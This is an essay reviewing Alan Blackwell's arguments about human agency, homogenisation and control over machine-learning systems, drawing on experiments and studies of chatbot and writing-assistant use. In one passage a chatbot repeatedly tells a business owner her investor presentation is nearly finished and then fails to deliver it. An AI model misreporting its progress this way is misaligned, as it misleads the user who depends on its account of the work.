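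The second experiment left out the beep and gave the movement a purpose, with a ghost moving left or right to win or lose ten points. Among the 47 people whose data the researchers analysed, the gap between the key press and the computer's voice seemed 42 milliseconds too short. The gap between the voice and the ghost's movement seemed 31 milliseconds too long, but this difference was not statistically significant. Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency over the computer's first action but not over the final outcome. Only this experiment supports the conclusion about the computer's first action, because the corresponding result in the earlier experiment was unclear.

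Errors varied with the length of the gap, so the researchers removed the effect of length with a regression and analysed the remaining errors. In an ordinary regression these average zero, so a negative figure means that a gap seemed short compared with the other gaps in the experiment, not necessarily compared with its actual length. The researchers report that the unadjusted errors showed a similar pattern. The difference between the two gaps is clear, but the finding that people felt no agency at all over the outcome is less certain.

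After each block of trials in the second experiment, participants also rated the extent to which they had caused the ghost's movement. They mostly credited themselves when they had chosen the direction and won points, but mostly did not when the computer had chosen, even if they had won. Didion and colleagues say that people see themselves as the cause when their command is specific and the outcome is meaningful. The ratings support the claim about specific commands, but they cannot show whether a meaningful outcome matters, because the researchers did not collect ratings in the first experiment, where the movement served no purpose.

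The participants' judgements were also correct, since the arrow keys controlled where the ghost went and the space bar did not. Binding, which is supposed to reflect the feeling of agency, was much the same in both cases. This result is what one would expect if binding reflects a causal link rather than control.

Didion and colleagues recommend that designers make people stop and think about their responsibility when they give a computer instructions, because the feeling alone won't prompt them to.

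### Why chatbot users report more agency

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that daily chatbot users most commonly experienced a stronger sense of agency. We might expect the opposite if handing work to a computer weakens that sense. Between April and July 2025, they studied 51 users in New York, Berlin and Singapore through video diaries and interviews of about two hours in people's homes and offices. One man in Singapore, whose son needed autism support, said that he could now test whether clinicians knew their subject and no longer felt out of control.

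These gains persisted despite serious failures. A business owner in the United States asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot, which she also credited with helping her leave a religious cult.

Beacock and colleagues define agency as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world, and they asked people how capable they felt after using AI over a long period. Coyle and Didion studied something quite different, intentional binding, which concerns one action and an effect that follows within a second. Both sets of findings could therefore be true of the same person. A woman who sends an email drafted by a chatbot might feel that she hardly wrote it and still think, with good reason, that her career is going better.

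Neither method measures actual power. Beacock and colleagues accept that some of the gains may be illusory or may come with the loss of skills that people will need later. One participant noticed he was about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and told himself he was getting dumb. Few participants felt more able to influence the labour market, government or AI itself. The study, which Google funded, recruited only people who used chatbots every day, so it excluded anyone who had felt disempowered and stopped using them.

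### The pull toward the average

Blackwell's second claim starts from the fact that a model compares its user with the people whose data trained it. He expects this often to produce "a regression toward the mean", in which the system corrects whatever is distinctive about the user toward what the model predicts. He thinks this threatens identity, because people mature by separating themselves from their families and others, and they need to see themselves as distinct. People now do much of this through profiles, photographs and posts, which they choose carefully, but they have less control over the models that companies infer from them. Blackwell fears that identities will shrink to "cute animals and saccharine sunsets".

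In statistics, regression to the mean is something else. Suppose that people average 50 words per minute on a typing test, and that their scores on two such tests have a correlation of 0.5 and the same spread. Someone who types 80 words per minute on the first test can expect to score

50 + 0.5 × (80 − 50) = 65

on the second. Her first score probably included some luck. Nothing has pulled her toward the average, and her ability may not have changed at all. The effect also works backwards in time: people with extreme scores on the second test tend to have had more ordinary scores on the first.

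A predictive system with little data about a person predicts that she is like most people. This can move her toward the average only if the system acts on the prediction, as when a phone replaces an unusual surname with a common word, or if she accepts what it suggests. Some systems, as Blackwell notes, learn from the user's own habits. These would lead her to repeat her past behavior instead.

Blackwell also mentions the Kinect, a Microsoft game controller that recognised body movements with a model trained on a large database of human actions. He writes that it excludes some users whose bodies do not match the training data, such as people with absent limbs. He cites no test of this, though it is plausible. Such users lose actual power, which can be established without timing measurements. But the Kinect excludes these users rather than pulling them toward the average. Adding more varied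 bodies to the training data might solve the problem without making anyone more alike.

Writing assistants are a better test of Blackwell's prediction. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, gave 118 people in India and the United States writing tasks about their own cultures, with and without suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions led Indian participants to adopt Western styles, changing both how they wrote and what they wrote about. Americans gained more efficiency from the suggestions than Indians did. This is close to what Blackwell predicted, except that the Indian writers moved toward the model's Western norms rather than toward the average of humanity, most of which is not Western.

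Revision by a model may even make people's essays unlike any that people wrote. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, along with an expert's comments on each. The students had revised their own essays, and the researchers asked three AI models to revise the same drafts using the same comments. The students made small changes in various directions, while the models made large changes in a common direction, moving the essays to a region of the researchers' map of meanings that contained no human essay. If the models had moved the essays toward the human average, the revised versions would have been among the human essays.

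This happened even when the researchers asked the models only to correct grammar. One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. One model, asked to correct the grammar, changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion. The researchers tested three small, cheap models from 2025, and stronger models may follow such instructions better.

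Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and randomly assigned 55 of them to have access to a chatbot. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70 per cent increase in essays that took no side, and heavy users were more likely to say that their essay was not in their own voice. This is weaker evidence than the revised essays provide, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and those with no strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write.

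People do resist prediction. In the experiments reported in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), participants who wrote short stories with AI edited its drafts considerably. Measured by meaning, the first drafts were on average 43 per cent more alike than the submitted stories. But in 19 of 28 tests, the submitted stories were still significantly more alike than stories written without AI.

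Most of these experiments compare groups of texts, whereas Blackwell is concerned with the individual. A hundred writers could all become more formal while each remained recognisable by their jokes or punctuation. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much individuality is lost. Researchers train a program to recognise authors from their own messages, then measure how much less often it succeeds after an AI assistant has rewritten them. If it recognised the author in 80 per cent of the originals and 50 per cent of the rewritten messages, the loss would be 30 percentage points.

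Some people welcome the change. One of Beacock's participants in Singapore said that her colleagues had noticed her speaking differently since she began using AI, and she credited it with earning her more respect from male colleagues and higher pay. If she chose this freely, Blackwell's appeal to self-determination gives no reason to object. But if colleagues respect only one way of talking, everyone at her office has a reason to adopt it, and they will sound more alike even if each of them chose well. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Anderson and colleagues that found a similar effect on ideas. People who used a language model had ideas more like one another's, even though each of them felt more productive.

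## Inspection and control: from the 2015 proposals to Moral Codes

Blackwell argues that people who want to correct what a system has inferred about them can do so only "at one remove". The system's behaviour comes from data, so they have to change the data and guess how that will affect the model. If the behaviour came from a written rule, they could edit the rule directly once they had learned its language.

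### Setting TiVo straight

TiVo, a digital video recorder, automatically recorded programmes it predicted its owner would like. In 2002 Jeffrey Zaslow wrote about it in the *Wall Street Journal* under the headline "If TiVo thinks you are gay, here's how to set it straight". A film executive in the article found that his TiVo kept recording programmes with gay themes. He recorded war films to correct it, and it switched to documentaries about Nazis. The model had generalised from his choice of war films in a way he had not foreseen.

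Blackwell notes that people later retold the story as a joke about surveillance, "my TiVo thinks I'm gay", which leaves out the problem of control. A recorder that sent no data out of the house would have kept the executive's viewing private but still filled its disk with programmes he didn't want.

TiVo's developers experimented with a "Teach TiVo" function that let users modify the inferred model. The company briefly released it as a test version, then concentrated on improving its algorithms. Blackwell learned this from the researcher Jennifer Rode in a personal communication, and he doesn't report why the company dropped the function. The experiment shows that such a control was possible, but not whether viewers wanted it.

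Instagram now offers something similar with its "Your Algorithm" page, introduced in December 2025 for its short videos, Reels. The page lists topics the system has inferred a user likes, and the user can ask for more or less of each. With a page like this, the film executive could have asked for less of one topic instead of outweighing it with war films. But the list is only a summary, and the ranking also depends on things like how long someone watches each video. A user who asks for fewer videos about diets still relies on an inferred model to recognise them.

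Blackwell also complains that licence agreements describe how a company collects data, but not what the resulting model will mean for users or who will benefit from it. People must either accept the whole agreement or do without the product. Blackwell wants them to have other ways of trading convenience against self-determination. For example, a viewer might let a recorder learn from her habits to choose programmes for her, but not to target advertising.

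Before training a model, a company usually knows what it intends to predict and why, and it could tell users that much. It could fairly object that it cannot yet describe the particular inferences the model will make, since nobody at TiVo planned the Nazi documentaries.

### Showing the features

Blackwell also proposes ways to make models easier to inspect, starting with the features they use. He recalls a 1986 class where the tutor asked how a computer might recognise a chair. If a student suggested four legs, a seat and a back, the tutor asked about stools and bean bags. If the student tried "something a person is sitting on", the tutor asked about a person sitting on a table. Blackwell concludes that people use sets of features to make judgements and refer to those features to explain them.

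This is harder with machine learning, because a large number of tiny features often works better than a few that a person could name. Blackwell prints the black and yellow "school bus" image beside one that looks like random noise, which a neural network also classified as a school bus. Both come from *Deep neural networks are easily fooled* (2014), by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune. Showing users the features would help them understand the first classification but not the second.

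Deep learning systems, which use neural networks with many layers, depend less on features that people have chosen. But Blackwell points out that cameras, sampling methods and survey forms determine what the data can contain before any learning begins. If a form offers only "married" and "single", a model trained on the answers cannot tell an unmarried couple from two people who live alone. A list of the model's features would not reveal that the form had left out this distinction.

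A clear explanation is of limited use if people can't act on it. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers about imaginary decisions. The doctors chose a drug dose with the help of an AI recommendation, and the teachers placed students in courses. Each participant looked at a mock-up screen and described what they would do. The researchers identified 12 categories of information that participants relied on and 60 actions they would take, from opening a patient's record to calling a pharmacist.

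Some of these "actions" were only changes in attitude. One doctor, asked what they would do with information about the model's variables, answered, "I think I would trust the application more." This is awkward for Blackwell's proposal, because an explanation that increases trust may make people less likely to question the system, without giving them any more control over it.

The study provides little evidence on whether explanations improve decisions, since participants only described what they would do. Mansi and colleagues also interviewed the professionals who would use such a system, not the patients and students it would make predictions about. Those people might want different information, such as how to challenge a decision.

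### Confidence and the cost of errors

A system that picks the more likely of two options does the same thing whether the odds are 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. Blackwell argues that users would benefit from knowing how close the odds were. Search engines and predictive text rank their suggestions, but they don't show whether the second is almost as likely as the first or a hundred times less likely.

Dasher, a text-entry program that Blackwell worked on with David Ward and David MacKay, does show this. The user writes by steering into boxes that contain letters, and each box contains smaller boxes for the letters that could come next. The size of each box depends on the probability a language model assigns to its letter. After "th", the box for "e" is large and the box for "q" is tiny. To make a box with probability p fill the screen, the user has to double the magnification log₂(1/p) times. A letter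 with probability 1/2 takes one doubling, and one with probability 1/32 takes five.

Dasher also avoids one problem with autocorrect. An unusual surname takes longer to write than a common word, but the program never replaces it with a more likely word.

Displaying a model's confidence is useful only if the numbers are reliable. Of the predictions given a probability of 80 per cent, about 80 per cent should be correct. In the school bus example, the networks that Nguyen and colleagues tested were highly confident about images that no person could recognise. A confidence display would have made these mistakes more convincing. A model's confidence is least trustworthy on unfamiliar inputs, where users most need a warning.

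The level of confidence needed depends on how much trouble a mistake causes. Machine learning researchers often consider 90 per cent accuracy a good result, but Blackwell points out that a user of such a system has to correct one action in ten. Unlike routine actions, corrections also take conscious attention. He concludes that a system that usually works may be less useful than one with no intelligence.

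An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a correct prediction saves one second, an error costs c seconds, and a proportion e of predictions are wrong. The average number of seconds saved per prediction is

(1 − e) × 1 − e × c

The net gain is zero when c = (1 − e)/e. Errors cancel the gain if 10 per cent of predictions are wrong and each error wastes nine seconds, or if 1 per cent are wrong and each wastes 99 seconds.

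By the same calculation, if an error wastes nine seconds, acting on a prediction is worthwhile only when it is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. A system that estimated these probabilities reliably could act on a prediction at 99 per cent and ask the user at 51 per cent.

Blackwell adds that a 1 per cent error rate may be more dangerous than a 10 per cent one, because people stop looking for errors. He cites no experiment, but the claim is plausible. Suppose a correct prediction saves the user one second, and she loses five seconds to an error she notices and ten minutes to one she doesn't. If 10 per cent of predictions are wrong and she stays alert enough to catch every error, she saves an average of 0.4 seconds per prediction. If 1 per cent are wrong and she misses one error in six, she loses time overall.

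### Rules of thumb and programming by example

Blackwell points out that people also understand the world through incomplete and selective data. He refers to psychological research on heuristics, the rules of thumb that people use to make decisions. He suggests that interfaces should support this kind of reasoning instead of correcting users based on data the users have never seen. For instance, a television viewer who chooses films by director could ask for everything by a particular director.

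But the research Blackwell cites is also about the biases that rules of thumb produce. Someone who thinks an email is safe because it carries her bank's logo needs the program to warn her that it may not be. Blackwell doesn't explain how a designer should decide when to support a user's reasoning and when to challenge it.

His suggestion about programming by example is more specific. In this style of programming, a person demonstrates a task and the system infers a rule for doing the rest. Suppose someone has a column of names in a spreadsheet and types "A. Turing" next to "Alan Turing". The system could infer several rules that fit:

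| Rule: first initial, followed by | Alan Turing | John von Neumann |
|---|---|---|
| The second word | A. Turing | J. von |
| The last word | A. Turing | J. Neumann |
| Everything after the first word | A. Turing | J. von Neumann |

If the system only fills in the column, the user has to spot any mistakes among what may be thousands of names, then supply another example and hope the system infers the right rule. If it displays the rule, she can correct it before the system applies it.

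Blackwell complains that companies promote such systems as ideal personal servants, although many lack a servant's basic courtesies, such as asking for confirmation or responding to a change of mind. He wants the systems to represent explicitly what they have inferred. Flash Fill, added to Microsoft Excel in 2013, completes a column without displaying a rule, while a later Excel feature, Formula by Example, suggests a formula that the user can read and edit.

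Blackwell had worked on this problem for years. The Crucible Network's *Inference and direct manipulation* describes a series of Cambridge projects that used machine learning to automate repetitive work, first in word processors and later in home devices. The projects led to Blackwell's "attention investment" framework, in which people who write a rule invest attention now in the hope of saving more later, and risk wasting it if the rule goes wrong. In 2001 he described SWYN, a system that inferred text-search patterns from examples and displayed them in a visual notation.

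### Moral Codes

In *Moral Codes* (2024), Blackwell makes readable notations the main remedy. The title is an acronym for "More Open Representations, Accessible to Learning, with Control Over Digital Expression", as Willard McCarty (2023) explained when he announced a draft of the book to a digital humanities mailing list. Christopher Newfield, whom Stephen Downes quotes, explains that open representations let people exchange information, access to learning lets them acquire it, and control over digital expression lets them express it.

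Blackwell argues that all software consists of representations of ourselves and the world. Programming languages are one kind of representation. He traces familiar interfaces, from the iPhone screen to Wikipedia, to earlier attempts to make programming suit people better, and thinks similar advances are still possible. New Books Network's *Alan F. Blackwell, "Moral Codes"* summarises the case as a need for "less AI and better programming languages". In McCarty's summary, a useful computer is one that people can instruct, understand and change on their own terms.

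AI systems are representations too, but Blackwell argues that the ambition behind them has been to represent human beings. He therefore places them in the tradition of Pygmalion and Frankenstein, and regards this kind of AI as literature rather than science. The description fits a chatbot designed to be someone's companion, but not a junk-mail filter or the language model in Dasher, since neither is designed to imitate a person.

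The book also returns to the reversed Turing test, in a form closer to Lanier's than to the 2015 paper's. As McCarty reports it, the easiest way to pass the test is to make humans more stupid.

In both works, Blackwell wants people to be able to understand and change what computers do for them. In the 2015 paper, he mostly accepts that systems will contain inferred models and asks designers to make them open to inspection. The stated goal of *Moral Codes* is to prioritise "direct specification of computer behavior" through notations that people can use and control. Blackwell had already compared learning a scripting language favourably with second-guessing an algorithm in the paper, but this was a small part of its argument, alongside proposals for displaying features and confidence.

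Unlike a display of features, a notation gives people something they can edit, but they have to learn it. Downes quotes a doubt that programming skills could spread in the United States, since most adults there don't finish a book in a year. The same passage also calls the effort "do or die".

Ko, Shapiro and colleagues write that educational programming languages, too, regularly exclude learners through assumptions about their ability, class, culture, language fluency and identity. A child who doesn't know English, for example, may have to learn what "while" and "repeat" mean as well as how to program.

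This is as much an argument for better languages as against relying on them. ACM's *AI Didn't Make Programming Easier. It Just Made It Differently Difficult* describes research by Soloway, Bonar and Ehrlich on loops, the instructions that make a program repeat something. Programmers were much more likely to write a loop correctly when the language let them express it the way they would naturally plan it. Some of the difficulty of programming therefore comes from the notation, which designers can change.

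### When AI writes the code

The book includes a chapter on AI that generates code, which has since become an ordinary way to program. By 2026, someone who has never programmed can describe a small application in plain language and get one that works. This weakens the paper's claim that people have to control machine learning systems by choosing the right data. It also raises the question of why most people should learn a notation at all.

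Suppose a woman asks an AI model to write a rule that moves messages with "prize" in the subject line to her junk folder unless she knows the sender. "Knows" could mean that the sender is in her address book, or that she has written to them before. The AI model has to interpret the word, and may do so without asking her, so the result still depends on an inferred model. Once written, though, the rule treats every message the same way. If an email from her new landlord ends up in junk, a programmer can find the line that sent it there.

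She may not be able to find it herself. She can ask the AI model to explain the code, but the explanation also comes from an inferred model and could be wrong. She can test the rule by sending herself a message from an unfamiliar address. Testing works well for finding faults she can imagine, and for many small programs it may be enough. It helps much less with a program that appears to work but stores her passwords where strangers can read them.

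Asking a model to change code has similar risks. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked models to correct students' grammar, the models also changed the students' arguments. A model asked to fix one line of a program may likewise alter others. Programmers can use a tool that lists every changed line, but the list is little help to someone who can't read code.

Expertise therefore still matters. *The Last Solo Programmers*, in Communications of the ACM, describes programmers who tell the AI what strategy to use to solve a problem, then carefully check its output, which requires a deep understanding of the solution. It compares them to carpenters, who use power tools to cut pieces to planned dimensions rather than asking the tools to make them a nice table.

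The woman with the junk mail could also ask an AI assistant to judge each message, without writing a rule. This might work better, since few people can list every kind of message they want to keep. She could correct the assistant in plain language, which is easier than choosing training data. But she would have no rule to read, and could not be sure how the assistant would apply her correction to the next message. For this kind of system, the 2015 proposals are more useful than a better programming language. The assistant could show her which features of a message it relied on, and ask her about the ones it was unsure of.
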